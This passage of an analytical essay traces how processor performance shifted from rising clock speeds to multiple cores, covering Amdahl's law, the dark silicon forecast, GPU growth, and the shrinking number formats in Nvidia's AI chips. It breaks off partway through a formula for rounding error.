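IBM had been selling a dual-core processor, the POWER4, since 2001. *POWER4 System Microarchitecture* (Tendler, Dodson and colleagues, 2001) describes how to combine the chips into servers with up to 32 processors. But IBM could still raise clock speeds. It had traditionally favoured complex designs that do more per cycle, but IBM's history of the chip quotes its engineers as saying that the company had now "opted to also embrace the speed-demon approach". The POWER4 reached 1.3 gigahertz, and in 2007 IBM sold a dual-core successor at 4.7 gigahertz.

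The POWER4 was therefore weak evidence that clock speeds were about to stall, but much better evidence of what would replace faster clocks. It showed that a manufacturer could put two fast cores on one chip and sell it to customers whose software could use both.

Sun Microsystems went further with Niagara, which it sold from late 2005 as the UltraSPARC T1. The chip had eight simple cores, each able to switch between four threads. A thread is a sequence of instructions that can run independently of others, such as the work of answering one visitor to a website. When a thread has to wait for data from memory, the core works on another. Kongetira, Aingaran and Olukotun write in *Niagara* that they designed the chip for low power and for commercial server programs, which have many threads to run. Olukotun's group at Stanford had already argued for putting several processors on one chip in 1996.

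Sun also chose its clock speed differently from Intel, whose engineers had started with a target frequency and designed the Pentium 4 to reach it. Kongetira's *Microarchitecture of the UltraSPARC-T1 CPU* lists Sun's rule as "Pick frequency optimized for Performance/Watt".

AMD, Intel's main rival in desktop processors, said in May 2004 that it could already make dual-core chips and would introduce them when it saw a market need, according to *Intel Drops Tejas, Xeon To Focus On Dual-Core Chips* (PunkerTFC, 2004), a Slashdot post summarising a Reuters report. In September, CRN's *Intel's Wave Of The Future* reported that AMD had demonstrated a dual-core server chip a week before Intel demonstrated its own technology. AMD's first dual-core chips also went on sale in April 2005.

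Intel also changed its plans for server chips before its plans for desktop chips. Tech Monitor reports that the company planned its Itanium processor Montecito as a single-core chip for late 2004, then redesigned it once it was clear that server customers preferred two cores to one faster, hotter core. Most of the early signs of the shift appeared outside desktop processors.

### What a second core is worth

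The case for two cores starts with the cube rule: if voltage can fall in proportion to frequency, switching power falls with the cube of speed. Suppose two identical cores replace one, and each runs at a fraction s of the original speed. Together they use as much power as the original core when

2s³ = 1, or s = 0.79

If the work divides evenly between them, they complete 2 × 0.79, or about 1.6 times as much per second.

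The whole gain comes from the lower voltage. If the voltage stays the same, power is proportional to speed, so each core has to run at half speed and the pair does no more work than the original. Real chips fall somewhere in between. If power grows with speed to the power a, then s = 2^(−1/a), and the combined throughput is 2s:

| How power grows with speed | a | Speed of each core | Combined throughput |
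|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage proportional to frequency | 3 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Revised Prescott's ratings | 2.7 | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| AMD operating points listed by Naffziger | 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Voltage fixed | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 1.6 figure is therefore close to the best case and applies to chips that designers had pushed as hard as Prescott. On the AMD chip, whose power use was less sensitive to clock speed, a second core at equal total power adds only 26 percent to performance.

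The speed of Intel's first dual-core desktop processor was close to what the cube rule predicts. Intel rated the fastest version at 3.2 gigahertz and 130 watts, compared with 3.8 gigahertz and 115 watts for the fastest single-core Pentium 4. Two cores at the old speed would use 230 watts. Under the cube rule, keeping them to 130 watts means running each at the cube root of 130/230, or 0.83, of the old speed, which is 3.1 gigahertz.

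Horowitz and colleagues describe parallelism as a way to improve performance with almost no extra energy. They say that distributing the data and collecting the results adds a modest overhead and, more seriously, that the program needs enough parallel work to keep all the units busy.

The same calculation shows why this gain can't be repeated indefinitely. By the cube rule, n cores using the same total power as one deliver n^(2/3) times its throughput, so four cores give about 2.5 times and eight give 4 times. This gain depends on lowering each core's voltage, and the industry had little room left to do that. Eight cores would each run at half the original voltage, or 0.6 volts for a 1.2-volt chip, and the cube rule is unreliable at voltages that low.

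Manufacturers could keep adding cores as transistors shrank, but at a fixed voltage and frequency, each doubling still raised power by a factor of 1.4. Doubling the number of cores every generation therefore required further power savings.

Chip area provides a separate argument for more cores. By Pollack's rule, a core's performance grows roughly with the square root of its area, so doubling the area to predict branches better or look further ahead for independent instructions multiplies performance by only about 1.4. Kahng's slides give a similar figure of 50 percent more performance for two to three times the area. Using the same extra area for a second copy of the core doubles throughput, if the software can use both cores.

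The two rules together show the choice that designers faced. Assume that doubling the amount of logic doubles the power at a given speed, and slow each design to 0.79 of the original speed to stay within the old power budget:

| Design, at equal power | One thread | Two or more threads |
|---|---|---|
| Original core | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One core of twice the area | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Two original cores | 0.79 | 1.59 |

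Two cores run a program with many threads 42 percent faster than one large core does. They run a single-threaded program 29 percent slower than the large core and 21 percent slower than the original chip. Pollack's rule also applies to smaller cores. Four cores, each a quarter of the original size, fit in the same area and together do twice the work of the original, but a single thread runs at half speed. Sun could accept slower single threads in a chip for web servers, but a desktop manufacturer could not.

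### Software that could use two cores

Most server software was ready for multiple cores. In 2001 Otellini said that most server operating systems and applications already split their work into threads, because many servers had more than one processor. In a 2004 demonstration of Montecito, an Intel manager promised 1.5 to 2 times the performance without recompiling the software (Otellini, 2004, *Keynote Transcript*).

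Otellini said in 2001 that "virtually none of the applications" on the desktop were multithreaded. Intel had conceived Hyper-Threading in 1999, partly to get parallel machines into programmers' hands. The technology makes one core appear to software as two. Intel announced it in 2001, when Otellini urged developers to thread their programs, and put it on sale in November 2002. He expected all of Intel's 32-bit server chips and about half of its higher-performance client chips to have it by the end of 2004.

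A desktop computer can use two cores without new programs, because the operating system can run a virus scan on one core while the user works on the other. Otellini gave similar examples, such as decoding high-definition video separately from the user interface. Dividing work this way makes a computer more responsive but doesn't speed up any single program, and few people run enough demanding programs at once to use eight cores.

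Speeding up one program means dividing its work among threads, which is hard to do correctly. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that holds 10. If both read the counter before either writes to it, both write 11, and one addition is lost. The programmer can prevent this by making each thread lock the counter while using it, but then threads wait for one another, and two threads that each hold a lock the other needs will wait forever. Such errors depend on exact timing, so a program may pass a thousand tests and fail on the next run.

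Herb Sutter (2005), a software architect at Microsoft, explained the consequences to programmers in *The Free Lunch Is Over*. For decades, unmodified programs had run faster on each new generation of processors. Sutter argued that most programs would now have to be written for concurrency to benefit fully from new processors. He expected this to be the biggest change in software development since object-oriented programming, which had taken many years to spread. Larger caches would still speed up existing programs, so the free gains would shrink but not disappear.

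Researchers had also been planning for faster clocks and had to change direction. Asanović, Bodik and colleagues at Berkeley (2006) set out a different programme in *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, after nearly two years of discussions among specialists in hardware, software and applications. They thought the industry's approach, which doubled the number of cores each generation and kept the old style of programming, might work for two to eight cores but would bring diminishing returns at 16 or 32. They recommended aiming for thousands of simple cores per chip. They also proposed judging new designs by 13 common patterns of computation, such as operations on dense matrices, instead of by the traditional benchmark programs, which were written for single processors.

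The Berkeley report described the switch to parallel processors as a retreat from the difficulty of making single processors faster, rather than the result of a breakthrough in parallel programming. Chipmakers needed something to sell in 2005 whether or not programmers could use it. When an industry adopts a replacement for that reason, the speed of adoption is poor evidence of how much users gained.

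### From gigahertz to model numbers

Clock speed had also been the main way to sell processors. Otellini acknowledged in 2004 that megahertz, and later gigahertz, had served as a "surrogate measure" of performance for about two decades. Intel benefited from this with the Pentium 4, whose clock speed exaggerated its advantage over chips that did more per cycle. Clock speed understated the performance of AMD's chips, so in 2001 AMD began labelling a 1.53-gigahertz processor "1800+".

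Intel followed in 2004 with a numbering scheme that *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* describes as intended to wean customers off gigahertz. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Stakes Its Vision of the PC Future with 775 Launch* lists the new model numbers, from the Pentium 4 520 at 2.8 gigahertz to the 560 at 3.6. Intel announced the scheme before it cancelled Tejas, so the new labels were a public sign that clock speed might soon matter less.

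Some sellers were uneasy about losing clock speed as a measure. Keith Josephson of Ion Computer Systems, which built computers for businesses, told CRN that there had been few ways to compare processors besides megahertz and cache size, and that the company now had to learn to explain a new approach to customers.

By September 2004 Otellini was saying that the industry was moving from asking how many chips were in a computer to asking "how many computers in a chip". Intel expected dual-core or multi-core chips to make up over 40 percent of its desktop shipments, 70 percent of notebook shipments and 80 percent of server shipments by the end of 2006.

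Core count is an even less reliable guide to performance than clock speed was. At equal power, going from one core to two raises throughput by only 26 to 59 percent, by the estimates above, and makes a single-threaded program slower. A performance trend that switched from gigahertz to core counts would have shown no slowdown. When a vendor changes the metric it advertises, it is safer to compare its old and new products on a third measure, such as the time to complete a fixed task within a fixed power budget.

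### Why the hardware changed faster

Intel could redirect its hardware in a year because it already had most of the parts. It had a working core to duplicate, a more efficient notebook design in production, and dual-core projects it could bring forward. A few executives could also reassign the engineers and reschedule the whole product line. Customers did not have to do anything at first, because old programs ran on the new chips unmodified.

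That compatibility also slowed the change in software. Owners of programs that still worked had little reason to pay for a difficult rewrite, especially while most customers had only one core. The change also depended on thousands of companies, each deciding about its own code, so no executive could order it. Intel could supply tools and training, and in February 2005 it said it would spend more on them.

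In 2003, a forecaster could have named multiple cores with some confidence as the likely replacement for faster clocks. The date was harder to predict, since Intel itself moved it by more than a year. Intel's announcements also covered only when the chips would go on sale, and the forecaster needed a separate date for when ordinary programs would run faster on them.

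## Measuring what parallelism gave back

Extra cores speed up only the part of a program that several threads can work on at once. Everything else runs on one core, at that core's speed. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, drew attention to this limit in 1967. Let the parallel share, f, be the fraction of a program's single-core running time that divides evenly among cores. On N cores, Amdahl's law gives

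speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Suppose a program needs 100 seconds on one core and spends 95 percent of that time on work that can run in parallel. On 16 cores, the serial part still takes 5 seconds and the parallel part takes 95/16, or 5.9 seconds. The program finishes in 10.9 seconds, a speedup of 9.1. If the parallel share is 99 percent, it finishes in 1 + 6.2 = 7.2 seconds, a speedup of 13.9.

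| Cores | Speedup at 95% parallel | Speedup at 99% parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| 64 | 15.4 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 20 | 100 |

With two or four cores, it hardly matters whether 95 or 99 percent of a program can run in parallel, so early dual-core results are a poor guide to how a program will run on 64 cores. As a rule of thumb, a program gets half the ideal speedup when its serial share is about 1/N, where N is the number of cores. That is roughly 6 percent for 16 cores and 0.01 percent for 10,000. These speedups are upper bounds, because Amdahl's law leaves out the time threads spend exchanging data and waiting for one another.

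### Single-thread speed after the stall

Serial code can't use extra cores, so its speed shows what the industry lost when clock speeds stopped rising. The usual source is a chart in the standard textbook *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025). The chart tracks the best processors on the SPEC integer benchmarks, a set of test programs that work mainly with whole numbers.

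| Period | Growth a year | Main reason given in the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 25% | Better manufacturing technology |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | New processor designs, and the switch to microprocessors |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | Limits on power and on how many instructions a core can overlap |
| 2011–2015 | Under 12% | Amdahl's law |
| Since 2015 | 9% | Slower growth in transistor counts |

An older version of the chart, reproduced in a blog post by the chip-design software company Cadence, ends at 3.5 percent a year, which is the source of the common claim that single-thread growth has fallen to a few percent. The newer figure is 9 percent, but it is not a pure single-thread measurement because the fastest scores since 2007 come from compilers that automatically split some of the work among cores. According to the textbook, this makes the speed of one core harder to judge.

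Other measurements show similar recent growth. *KHARMA* (2024), on physics simulation software, fits a trend to single-core scores on PassMark, a general benchmark, and finds growth of about 9 percent a year since 2008. It attributes most of that to cores completing more instructions per clock cycle. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) tracks the average desktop system, rather than the fastest, on SPEC's integer tests. Growth was about 26 percent a year on the 1990s versions of the benchmark, 14 percent on the 2000 and 2007 versions, and 10.5 percent on the 2017 version.

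The size of the slowdown therefore depends on whether you follow the best machines or the average desktop. Preshing on Programming's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) found that performance on SPEC's integer tests rose 28-fold in the eight years before 2004, or 52 percent a year, and 4.6-fold in the eight years after, or 21 percent a year. Both rates are close to the textbook's. The average desktop slowed much less because it had never improved as fast.

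By the textbook's rates, single-thread performance rose about 15-fold between 2004 and 2024, while Intel's top clock speed rose 1.6-fold. Serial programs therefore kept getting much faster after clock speeds nearly stopped rising. But at the old rate of 52 percent a year, the gain would have been more than 4,000-fold.

### The dark silicon forecast

Six years after Intel released its first dual-core desktop chips, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues combined three models to estimate how much performance more cores could still add (*Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, 2011). Their benchmark was a doubling of performance every generation, or a 32-fold gain over the five generations they expected between 45 and 8 nanometres.

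The device model describes how transistors would improve. One version uses the ITRS's 2010 projections, in which clock speed rises 3.85-fold by 2024 and a core's power falls to 12 percent of its 45-nanometre value. The other uses Borkar's more cautious figures, in which clock speed rises only 34 percent by 2018 and power falls to 22 percent.

The core model describes what a faster core costs. The researchers collected data on 152 real processors and used 20 Intel and AMD chips at 45 nanometres to find the least power a core needs to reach each SPEC score, q. They estimated areas from photographs of four designs. The fitted curves are

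power in watts = 0.0002q³ + 0.0009q² + 0.3859q − 0.0301

area in square millimetres = 0.0152q² + 0.0265q + 7.4393

By these curves, doubling a core's score from 20 to 40 takes about three times the power and 2.3 times the area.

The multicore model then adds cores to a chip until they reach 111 square millimetres or 125 watts, whichever comes first. These limits match the area and power of the cores in a four-core Intel chip at 45 nanometres. The model uses Amdahl's law to calculate the speedup, and a more detailed version includes the effects of caches and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory.

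The researchers searched for the best chip design for each of 12 programs in the PARSEC benchmark set. Between 75 and 99.99 percent of each program's work could run in parallel. They considered chips with a few complex cores, like ordinary processors, and chips with many simple ones, like graphics processors. They also considered chips that combined one large core for serial work with many small ones, and chips that could fuse small cores into a large one when needed. They stopped adding cores when the chip ran out of area or power, or when doubling the number of cores would improve performance by less than 10 percent.

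With the ITRS projections, the average speedup by 2024 was 7.9-fold, or 16 percent a year. With Borkar's figures, it was 3.7-fold by 2018, or 14 percent a year. The "nearly 24-fold gap" in the paper's abstract is the difference between the 32-fold target and the 7.9-fold speedup, which means the target was about four times the speedup.

Power limits would also leave much of the chip unused. In the MIRI interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), the paper's lead author defines dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that must stay switched off for this reason. The paper forecast that 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres.

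In one of the paper's examples, an Intel core that occupies 22.3 square millimetres and uses 15.6 watts at 45 nanometres would shrink to 0.71 square millimetres and 1.88 watts at 8 nanometres. Part of the chip would be dark because the core's area falls 31-fold while its power falls only 8-fold. About 156 of these cores would fit in the area budget, but there would be enough power to run only 67, which leaves 57 percent of the area dark. With Borkar's power figures, the chip could run only 36.

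Power and a lack of parallel work both limited the gains. When the researchers raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than tenfold because they had too little parallel work. When they instead kept the power limit and raised the parallel share to 99 percent, most programs reached only about 15-fold. Removing either limit alone would still have left gains short of the 32-fold target needed to continue the trend.

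The National Research Council similarly warned that year that chips with many cores would reach full-chip power limits within a few years. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) replied within months, in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, that these limits did not force designers to leave cores switched off.

### What chips delivered by 2024

The trends in *KHARMA* are the closest check on the forecast. They also cover whole processors and the peak arithmetic speed of graphics processors (GPUs). The table extends each rate over the 14 years from 2010 to 2024.

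| Forecast or trend | Growth a year | Gain over 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every generation | 28% | 32-fold |
| Forecast with ITRS projections | 16% | 7.9-fold |
| Forecast with Borkar's figures | 14% | 6.3-fold |
| PassMark, one core | 9% | 3.2-fold |
| PassMark, whole processor | 32% | 48-fold |
| GPU peak arithmetic speed | 40% | 116-fold |

On this evidence, whole processors beat both the forecast and the target that the researchers thought was out of reach. But the comparison exaggerates the margin over the forecast in two ways. PassMark runs its tests on all cores at once for its full score, so that score hardly reflects how serial code slows a chip. The forecast also held area and power fixed, while manufacturers sold larger chips that used more power. If the best processors of 2024 used three times as much power as those of 2010, dividing by three would leave a 16-fold gain,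 still twice the forecast. A proper test would run the same 12 programs on a recent chip held to 125 watts and the original core area.

Some of the paper's assumptions were too optimistic. Under the ITRS projections, clock speed would rise 3.85-fold, taking a 3.2-gigahertz chip to 12.3 gigahertz in 2024, twice Intel's actual peak. The researchers thought these projections much too optimistic. Borkar's figures imply 4.3 gigahertz by 2018, which was much closer.

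Designers also used some of the extra transistors to add to each core, which helped serial code that more cores could not speed up. Kogge found that, as a result, cores shrank much more slowly than their transistors did. By that trend, each generation fitted only about 1.25 times as many cores into the same area, rather than the twice as many that would have fitted if the core design had not changed.

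Chipmakers avoided some of the dark area by running cores slowly instead of switching them off. The power limit then lowers speed across the chip, as happens when all 24 cores of Intel's i9-14900KS are busy.

The paper suggested that the multicore era might end in 2014, after nine years. In slides for a talk, Hennessy (2020) dates the era from 2005 to 2017 and says Amdahl's law ended its "easy" phase. Core counts kept rising after both dates, but by then most programs gained less from each increase.

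### Why lowering the voltage stops helping

By the cube rule, eight cores at reduced voltage can do four times the work of one for the same power, if the work divides evenly. Most programs gain less, since their serial part also runs on a slowed core. N cores that share the original power budget each run at N^(−1/3) of the original speed, so

speedup at equal power = N^(−1/3) / ((1 − f) + f/N)

For a program that is 95 percent parallel, eight cores give a speedup of 3.0 and 16 give 3.6. The speedup peaks at 4.0 with 38 cores, and adding more cores slows the program down. Using 38 cores is unrealistic, because each would have to run at 30 percent of the original voltage. On a 1.2-volt chip that is 0.36 volts, close to the threshold voltage of many transistors.

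The cube rule fails there, because near the threshold clock speed falls exponentially instead of in proportion to voltage. Each task then takes much longer, and the transistors leak the whole time. The energy for a task is

energy = C × V² + leakage current × V × time

Lowering the voltage shrinks the first term, but eventually the second grows faster than the first shrinks. Energy use is lowest at the voltage where the two changes cancel.

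In *Limits of Parallelism and Boosting in Dim Silicon* (2013), Pinckney, Dreslinski and colleagues calculated this minimum for six manufacturing processes, from 180 to 32 nanometres. They lowered the voltage and added enough cores to finish each task in the same time as one core at full voltage. When they counted only leakage, the best voltage at 32 nanometres was about 0.3 volts, 0.1 volts above the threshold. But cores run so slowly at that voltage that matching the speed of one full-voltage core could take hundreds or thousands of them, and no real program uses that many efficiently.

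They then simulated up to 64 cores on a set of parallel scientific programs. One program ran only ten times faster on 64 cores than on one. Serial code raised the best voltage by 0.025 to 0.15 volts, and delays in memory and in communication between cores raised it further. With all three included, the saving at 32 nanometres was about fourfold. A typical program reached that saving with about 12 cores, and none benefited from more than 25.

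A fourfold saving is large, but designers can get it only once, and the amount depends heavily on the program. When only leakage and serial code were counted, the saving fell from nearly sixfold for perfectly parallel code to twofold when 15 percent of the work was serial, and to nothing at 50 percent. Briefly raising one core to full voltage for the serial part recovered some of the loss. At 15 percent, for example, it raised the saving from twofold to 3.3-fold.

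The available saving also shrank from one generation to the next, because normal supply voltages had fallen closer to the threshold voltage, leaving less room to lower them, and the transistors leaked more. A forecast based on the measured benefit of extra cores in an older process would have overestimated the benefit in a newer one.

*Dark vs. Dim Silicon and Near-Threshold Computing Extended* reaches a similar result with a different model. In that study, low-voltage cores raise total throughput, but the gain is large only for programs with very high parallelism. It also reports that circuits built for one kind of task become more efficient as the number of cores grows.

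### Why matrix work kept growing

Multiplying large matrices is close to the ideal case for parallel hardware. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices produces nearly 17 million entries. Each entry is a sum of 4,096 products, and none depends on another, so a chip can compute them in any order. The calculation also uses every input number 4,096 times, so a chip that keeps data close to its arithmetic units can do many operations for each number it fetches from memory.

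GPUs suit this kind of work because they issue one instruction to many arithmetic units at once. They need less of the control circuitry that a CPU core uses to predict branches and find independent instructions, which leaves more chip area and power for arithmetic.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found that the gain depended on the workload. On the PARSEC programs, their GPU-like chips gained only 2.7-fold by 2024, about a third as much as the CPU-like ones. Ray tracing, a graphics calculation that follows many separate rays of light, was the most important exception to their 7.9-fold average. When they applied their method to it, the best chip at 8 nanometres had 4,864 cores, and only 8 percent of the chip was dark.

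The speed of matrix work later grew about as fast as the speed of serial code had before the stall. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak speed on 32-bit numbers grew 51 percent a year, doubling every 1.67 years, partly because Nvidia added circuits built for matrix arithmetic. The textbook's rate for single-thread performance between 1986 and 2003 is 52 percent a year. However, the GPU figure is a theoretical maximum, while the single-thread figure comes from running real programs.

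As peak speeds rose, release prices doubled about every five years and power about every 15. Memory bandwidth grew only about 23 percent a year, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A program that does little arithmetic on each number it fetches therefore sped up less than half as much per year as peak speed did, however parallel it was.

Researchers disagree about what drove the growth. *Predicting GPU Performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyses 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Core count alone accounts for 94 percent of the variation in their performance on a logarithmic scale, and clock speed alone for 48 percent. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), based on more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs, calls higher clock speed the most important factor and says larger chips and higher power limits also contributed.

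Core counts, clock speeds and power limits all rose together, so a correlation can't fully separate their effects. But clock speed can't explain most of a 100-fold rise in performance. Even if GPU clocks had tripled during that rise, they would account for only ln 3/ln 100, or 24 percent, of the growth on a log scale.

Adding parallel units has a limit too. Epoch AI projects that GPU performance will level off between 2027 and 2035, first because transistors stop shrinking and then because designers can't build useful cores from fewer transistors. Its model leaves out stacked chips and new kinds of device, so the dates are uncertain. Epoch AI also assumes that AI programs can keep using more cores.

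### Valuing a replacement for each workload

Multiple cores were worth almost nothing to serial programs and a great deal to matrix work, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate for each workload. The first thing to measure is the serial share. If a program runs S times faster on N cores than on one, Amdahl's law gives

serial share = (N/S − 1) / (N − 1)

The scientific program that ran ten times faster on 64 cores than on one has a serial share of (6.4 − 1)/63, or 8.6 percent, so no number of cores can make it run more than about 12 times faster. The test should use as many cores as possible, because small differences in the serial share are hard to see with only two or four.

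The forecaster then needs separate estimates of how fast each core will be and how many cores the power budget allows. The PassMark trends show how much the answer can vary. Between 2010 and 2024, one core became 3.2 times as fast and a whole processor 48 times, equivalent to about 15 times as many cores. Starting from four cores, that means 60:

| Parallel share | Gain, 2010–2024 | Growth a year |
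|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2-fold | 9% |
| 80% | 6.0-fold | 14% |
| 90% | 9.0-fold | 17% |
| 95% | 14-fold | 21% |
| 99% | 31-fold | 28% |
| 100% | 48-fold | 32% |

The 7.9-fold gain that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues projected falls between the rows for 80 and 90 percent, so their forecast may have been about right for many real programs, even though whole-processor scores rose much faster. Even perfectly parallel code on ordinary processors gained more slowly than serial code had before 2003.

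Programmers can raise the parallel share by rewriting the program. In this example, raising it from 80 to 95 percent more than doubles the gain. Users may also choose larger problems, which often have a smaller serial share because the parallel work grows while the setup takes about as long as before. Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size, so it understates the value of parallel hardware to someone who can use a bigger calculation. For work that depends on memory, the forecaster should use the growth of bandwidth as a ceiling.

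Estimates for different workloads also have to be combined by adding running times, not by averaging the gains. Suppose a company's computers spent half their time in 2010 on serial code, which ran 3.2 times faster by 2024, and half on perfectly parallel code, which ran 48 times faster. In 2024, the same work would take 0.5/3.2 + 0.5/48, or about 0.17, of the original time. The overall gain is sixfold, while the average of the two gains is about 26, and serial code now takes up 94 percent of the running time.

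## Applying the method to number formats in AI chips

Most of the arithmetic in AI models is matrix multiplication, and the numbers in the matrices don't need to be very exact. Since 2012, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has shrunk each number from 32 bits to 4. That used up three of the five halvings between 32 bits and one. The steps that worked on the clock-speed record can also show how much the remaining two halvings are worth.

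Most of these formats are floating-point, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its scale and fraction bits that set its precision. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four.

### What halving the bits saves

A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication on paper. It combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, then adds up the results. Two 8-bit numbers give 64 combinations and two 4-bit numbers give 16, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Memory traffic is proportional to the number of bits, so halving the bits only halves the traffic.

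Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published the cost of each operation in an older 45-nanometre process. These figures come from Dally (2023), *Hardware for Deep Learning*:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 | 282 |
| FP32 multiply | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| FP16 multiply | 1.1 | 1,640 |
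| FP32 add | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| FP16 add | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Read 32 bits from main memory | 640 | – |

Going from 32-bit to 8-bit integers halves the width twice and cuts the energy of a multiply 15.5-fold, close to the 16-fold cut that the rule predicts. Going from FP32 to FP16 cuts the energy of a multiply 3.4-fold, but that of an add only about 2.3-fold. Even reading from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit uses more energy than any of these calculations.

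The saving on a whole chip therefore lies between twofold and fourfold, and it approaches twofold as the multipliers shrink. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator that Dally describes, arithmetic used 47 percent of the energy, and storing and moving data used the rest. With that split, the first halving of bit width cuts total energy 2.6-fold, the second 2.4-fold and the third 2.2-fold.

At four bits, the multiplier can't shrink much further. An FP4 number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so the circuit only multiplies pairs of two-bit significands. Chips also add the products in a wider format to limit the buildup of rounding errors, and those adders don't shrink with the inputs.

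### Splitting the 5,000-fold gain

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) compares Nvidia's K20X GPU from 2012, which could do 3.94 trillion operations per second, with its B200 from 2024, which can do 20,000 trillion. The slides divide this roughly 5,000-fold gain into five factors. The last two columns convert each factor into an annual rate and a share of the total growth on a log scale.

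| Source | Factor over 12 years | Growth a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 | 33% | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 23% | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | 10% | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 6% | 8% |
| Die area | 2 | 6% | 8% |
| All five | 4,800 | 103% | 100% |

Performance therefore grew 2.03-fold a year. Without the narrower formats it would have grown about 1.52-fold a year, and with better manufacturing alone 1.10-fold.

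The factors are rounded and may overlap. The four other than die area should also raise performance per watt, and their product is 2,400, but the same slides give an efficiency gain of 1,250-fold. The breakdown could therefore be off by a factor of about two. An error of that size would change the annual rate by six percentage points for a factor the size of sparsity, but would not change the order of the list.

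The 32-fold gain from formats is half of what three halvings of the number of bits would give if each brought a fourfold gain. Dally's 2023 slides, which covered the period before FP4, listed a 16-fold gain from formats, so the step from eight bits to four added only a factor of two. The hardware shows the same doubling. Nvidia (2024) lists 4,096 multiply-adds per clock cycle in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4 for one Blackwell processing block, the unit that the B200 repeats across the chip. Multiplying each count by the number of bits gives 65,536, which suggests that the wiring that delivers the numbers sets the speed, rather than the multipliers.

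If every halving of bit width had only doubled performance, formats would account for a factor of 8 and everything else for a factor of 625, or growth of 71 percent a year. A forecaster should consider both splits when explaining past gains, but a factor of two is the better guess for the next halving.

Comparing the two sets of slides also shows the gain from the latest generation alone. The peak rose fivefold from the H100 of 2022 to the B200. Number formats contributed a factor of 2, die area another factor of 2 and the manufacturing process a factor of 1.2, which multiply to 4.8. Complex instructions and sparsity contributed nothing.

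### Which of the other gains are left

The gain from complex instructions is nearly used up. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch an instruction and its inputs, however much the instruction does. In 2012 one instruction performed a single multiply-add, which took 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead was 20 times the energy used for the arithmetic. A matrix instruction that Nvidia introduced in 2017 performs 64 multiply-adds for 110 picojoules. Counting the overhead, the energy per multiply-add fell from 31.5 picojoules to 2.2, a 14-fold gain that is close to the 12.5-fold gain in Dally's breakdown. In a talk at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026), *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, put the overhead on current GPUs at about 11 percent. Removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.12.

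Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips since 2020 have supported a pattern in which software sets two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero, so the chip does half the multiplications. The next step would be to keep one weight in four, if models remain accurate enough. But the benefit of sparsity has shrunk on recent chips. The GB300 of 2025 reaches 15 petaflops (15,000 trillion operations per second) in FP4 without sparsity and 20 with it, a gain of a third instead of a doubling.

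The factor for die area came from putting two dies in one package and calling them one GPU. Dally admitted in the 2026 talk that "we kind of cheated a little bit". Each die is already about as large as a chipmaker's equipment can print in one exposure. Nvidia can add more dies, but a GPU with four costs roughly as much to make and run as two GPUs with two each, so adding dies improves performance per chip but hardly improves it per dollar or per watt.

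That leaves the manufacturing process, where gains are repeatable for now but slow. Process names shrank from 28 nanometres to 4, a factor of seven, but Dally measured a threefold gain in performance per watt. With formats and complex instructions both exhausted, the remaining three factors multiply to a 12-fold gain, or 23 percent a year.

### The cost of going below four bits

FP4 has only 15 distinct values, so it can't cover the range of numbers in a model on its own. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, stores an eight-bit scale factor with every 16 numbers, and the chip multiplies all 16 by it. NVFP4 therefore uses (16 × 4 + 8)/16, or 4.5 bits per number. The comparable eight-bit format, MXFP8, has one scale factor for every 32 numbers and uses 8.25 bits per number, so the last halving, from eight bits to four, cut memory traffic 1.8-fold rather than twofold.

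The scale factors take up more of the total as the numbers shrink:

| Bits per number, before scaling | One scale factor per 8 numbers | Per 16 | Per 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

With groups of 16, going from four bits to two cuts memory traffic by a factor of 1.8, and going from two bits to one cuts it by another factor of 1.67. Together, the two halvings cut traffic by a factor of 3 instead of 4. If two-bit numbers need groups of eight to stay accurate, the first halving cuts traffic by a factor of only 1.5.

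Nvidia has already used two other tricks to make four bits work. One is to choose the range of the format well. Suppose a chip rounds values to evenly spaced levels between −s and s with B bits. The average squared rounding error is then

s² × 4^(−B) / 3

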